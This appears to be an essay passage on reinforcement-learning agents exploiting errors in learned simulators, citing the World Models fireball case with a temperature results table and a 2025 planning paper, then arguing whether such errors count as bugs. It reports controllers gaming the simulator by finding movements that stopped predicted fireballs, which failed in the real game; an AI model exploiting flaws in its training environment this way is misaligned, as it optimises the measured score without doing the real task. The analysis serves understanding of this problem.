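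David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the best-known exploit of such a simulator in *World Models* (2018). They used a shooting game in which monsters throw fireballs and the agent must dodge them for as long as possible. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a network to predict what would happen next, and used an evolution strategy to train a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions.

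Some controllers found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. In the real game, moving has no such effect, and these controllers soon died.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the predictions more random. A setting called the temperature controls this, and at 1.00 the simulator is as random as its training made it. The scores are the average number of time steps the agent survived, with a limit of 2,100:

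| Temperature | Learned simulator | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller almost never died in the simulator but did slightly worse in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which survived for about 210 steps. The best controller came from a simulator that was more random than the training data justified. Ha and Schmidhuber's added randomness made the simulator's false predictions too unreliable to exploit, without correcting them.

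More recent learned simulators have the same weakness. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues studied planners that repeatedly adjust a sequence of actions in whichever direction most improves the predicted result. This search can lead to situations absent from the training data, where the predicted improvement may be false. One of their remedies is to run the planner's actions in the true environment and train the simulator on what happens.

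### Is a wrong prediction a bug?

One answer is that a learned simulator's errors do count as bugs, because the simulator is supposed to behave like the real system and doesn't. As with an emulator, anyone can check it against the real system. The test then gives the right result for the fireball agent, whose success depended on false predictions. The real game replaces the corrected environment in the formula for dependence, which gives 2,086 − 193 = 1,893 steps for the controller trained at the lowest temperature.

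A learned simulator is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so on this view it consists largely of bugs. A researcher who finds one learns nothing about a particular solution. Judging the solution requires a comparison with the real system, and a researcher who can make that comparison already knows whether the agent can dodge fireballs.

The other answer is no, because the wrong prediction is an approximation error. The computer carried out the network's arithmetic correctly, and the training procedure reduced the average error on the recorded games, as its programmers intended. There was no guarantee that the predictions would be right for movements that rarely occurred in those games. On this view, the fireball agent is an example of an exploit without a bug, much like the swimmers that gained energy from Euler's method.

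The second answer seems better, mainly because it allows for real bugs in learned simulators. Suppose a programmer accidentally pairs each recorded action with the picture from one step too early. The network will learn the wrong consequences for every action, and more recordings made the same way won't help. That is a bug, and correcting one line and retraining would fix it. The fireball problem has no such line to correct. Researchers can record the movements that fooled the network and retrain it on them, but the new network will have errors of its own, and the next controller will search for those.
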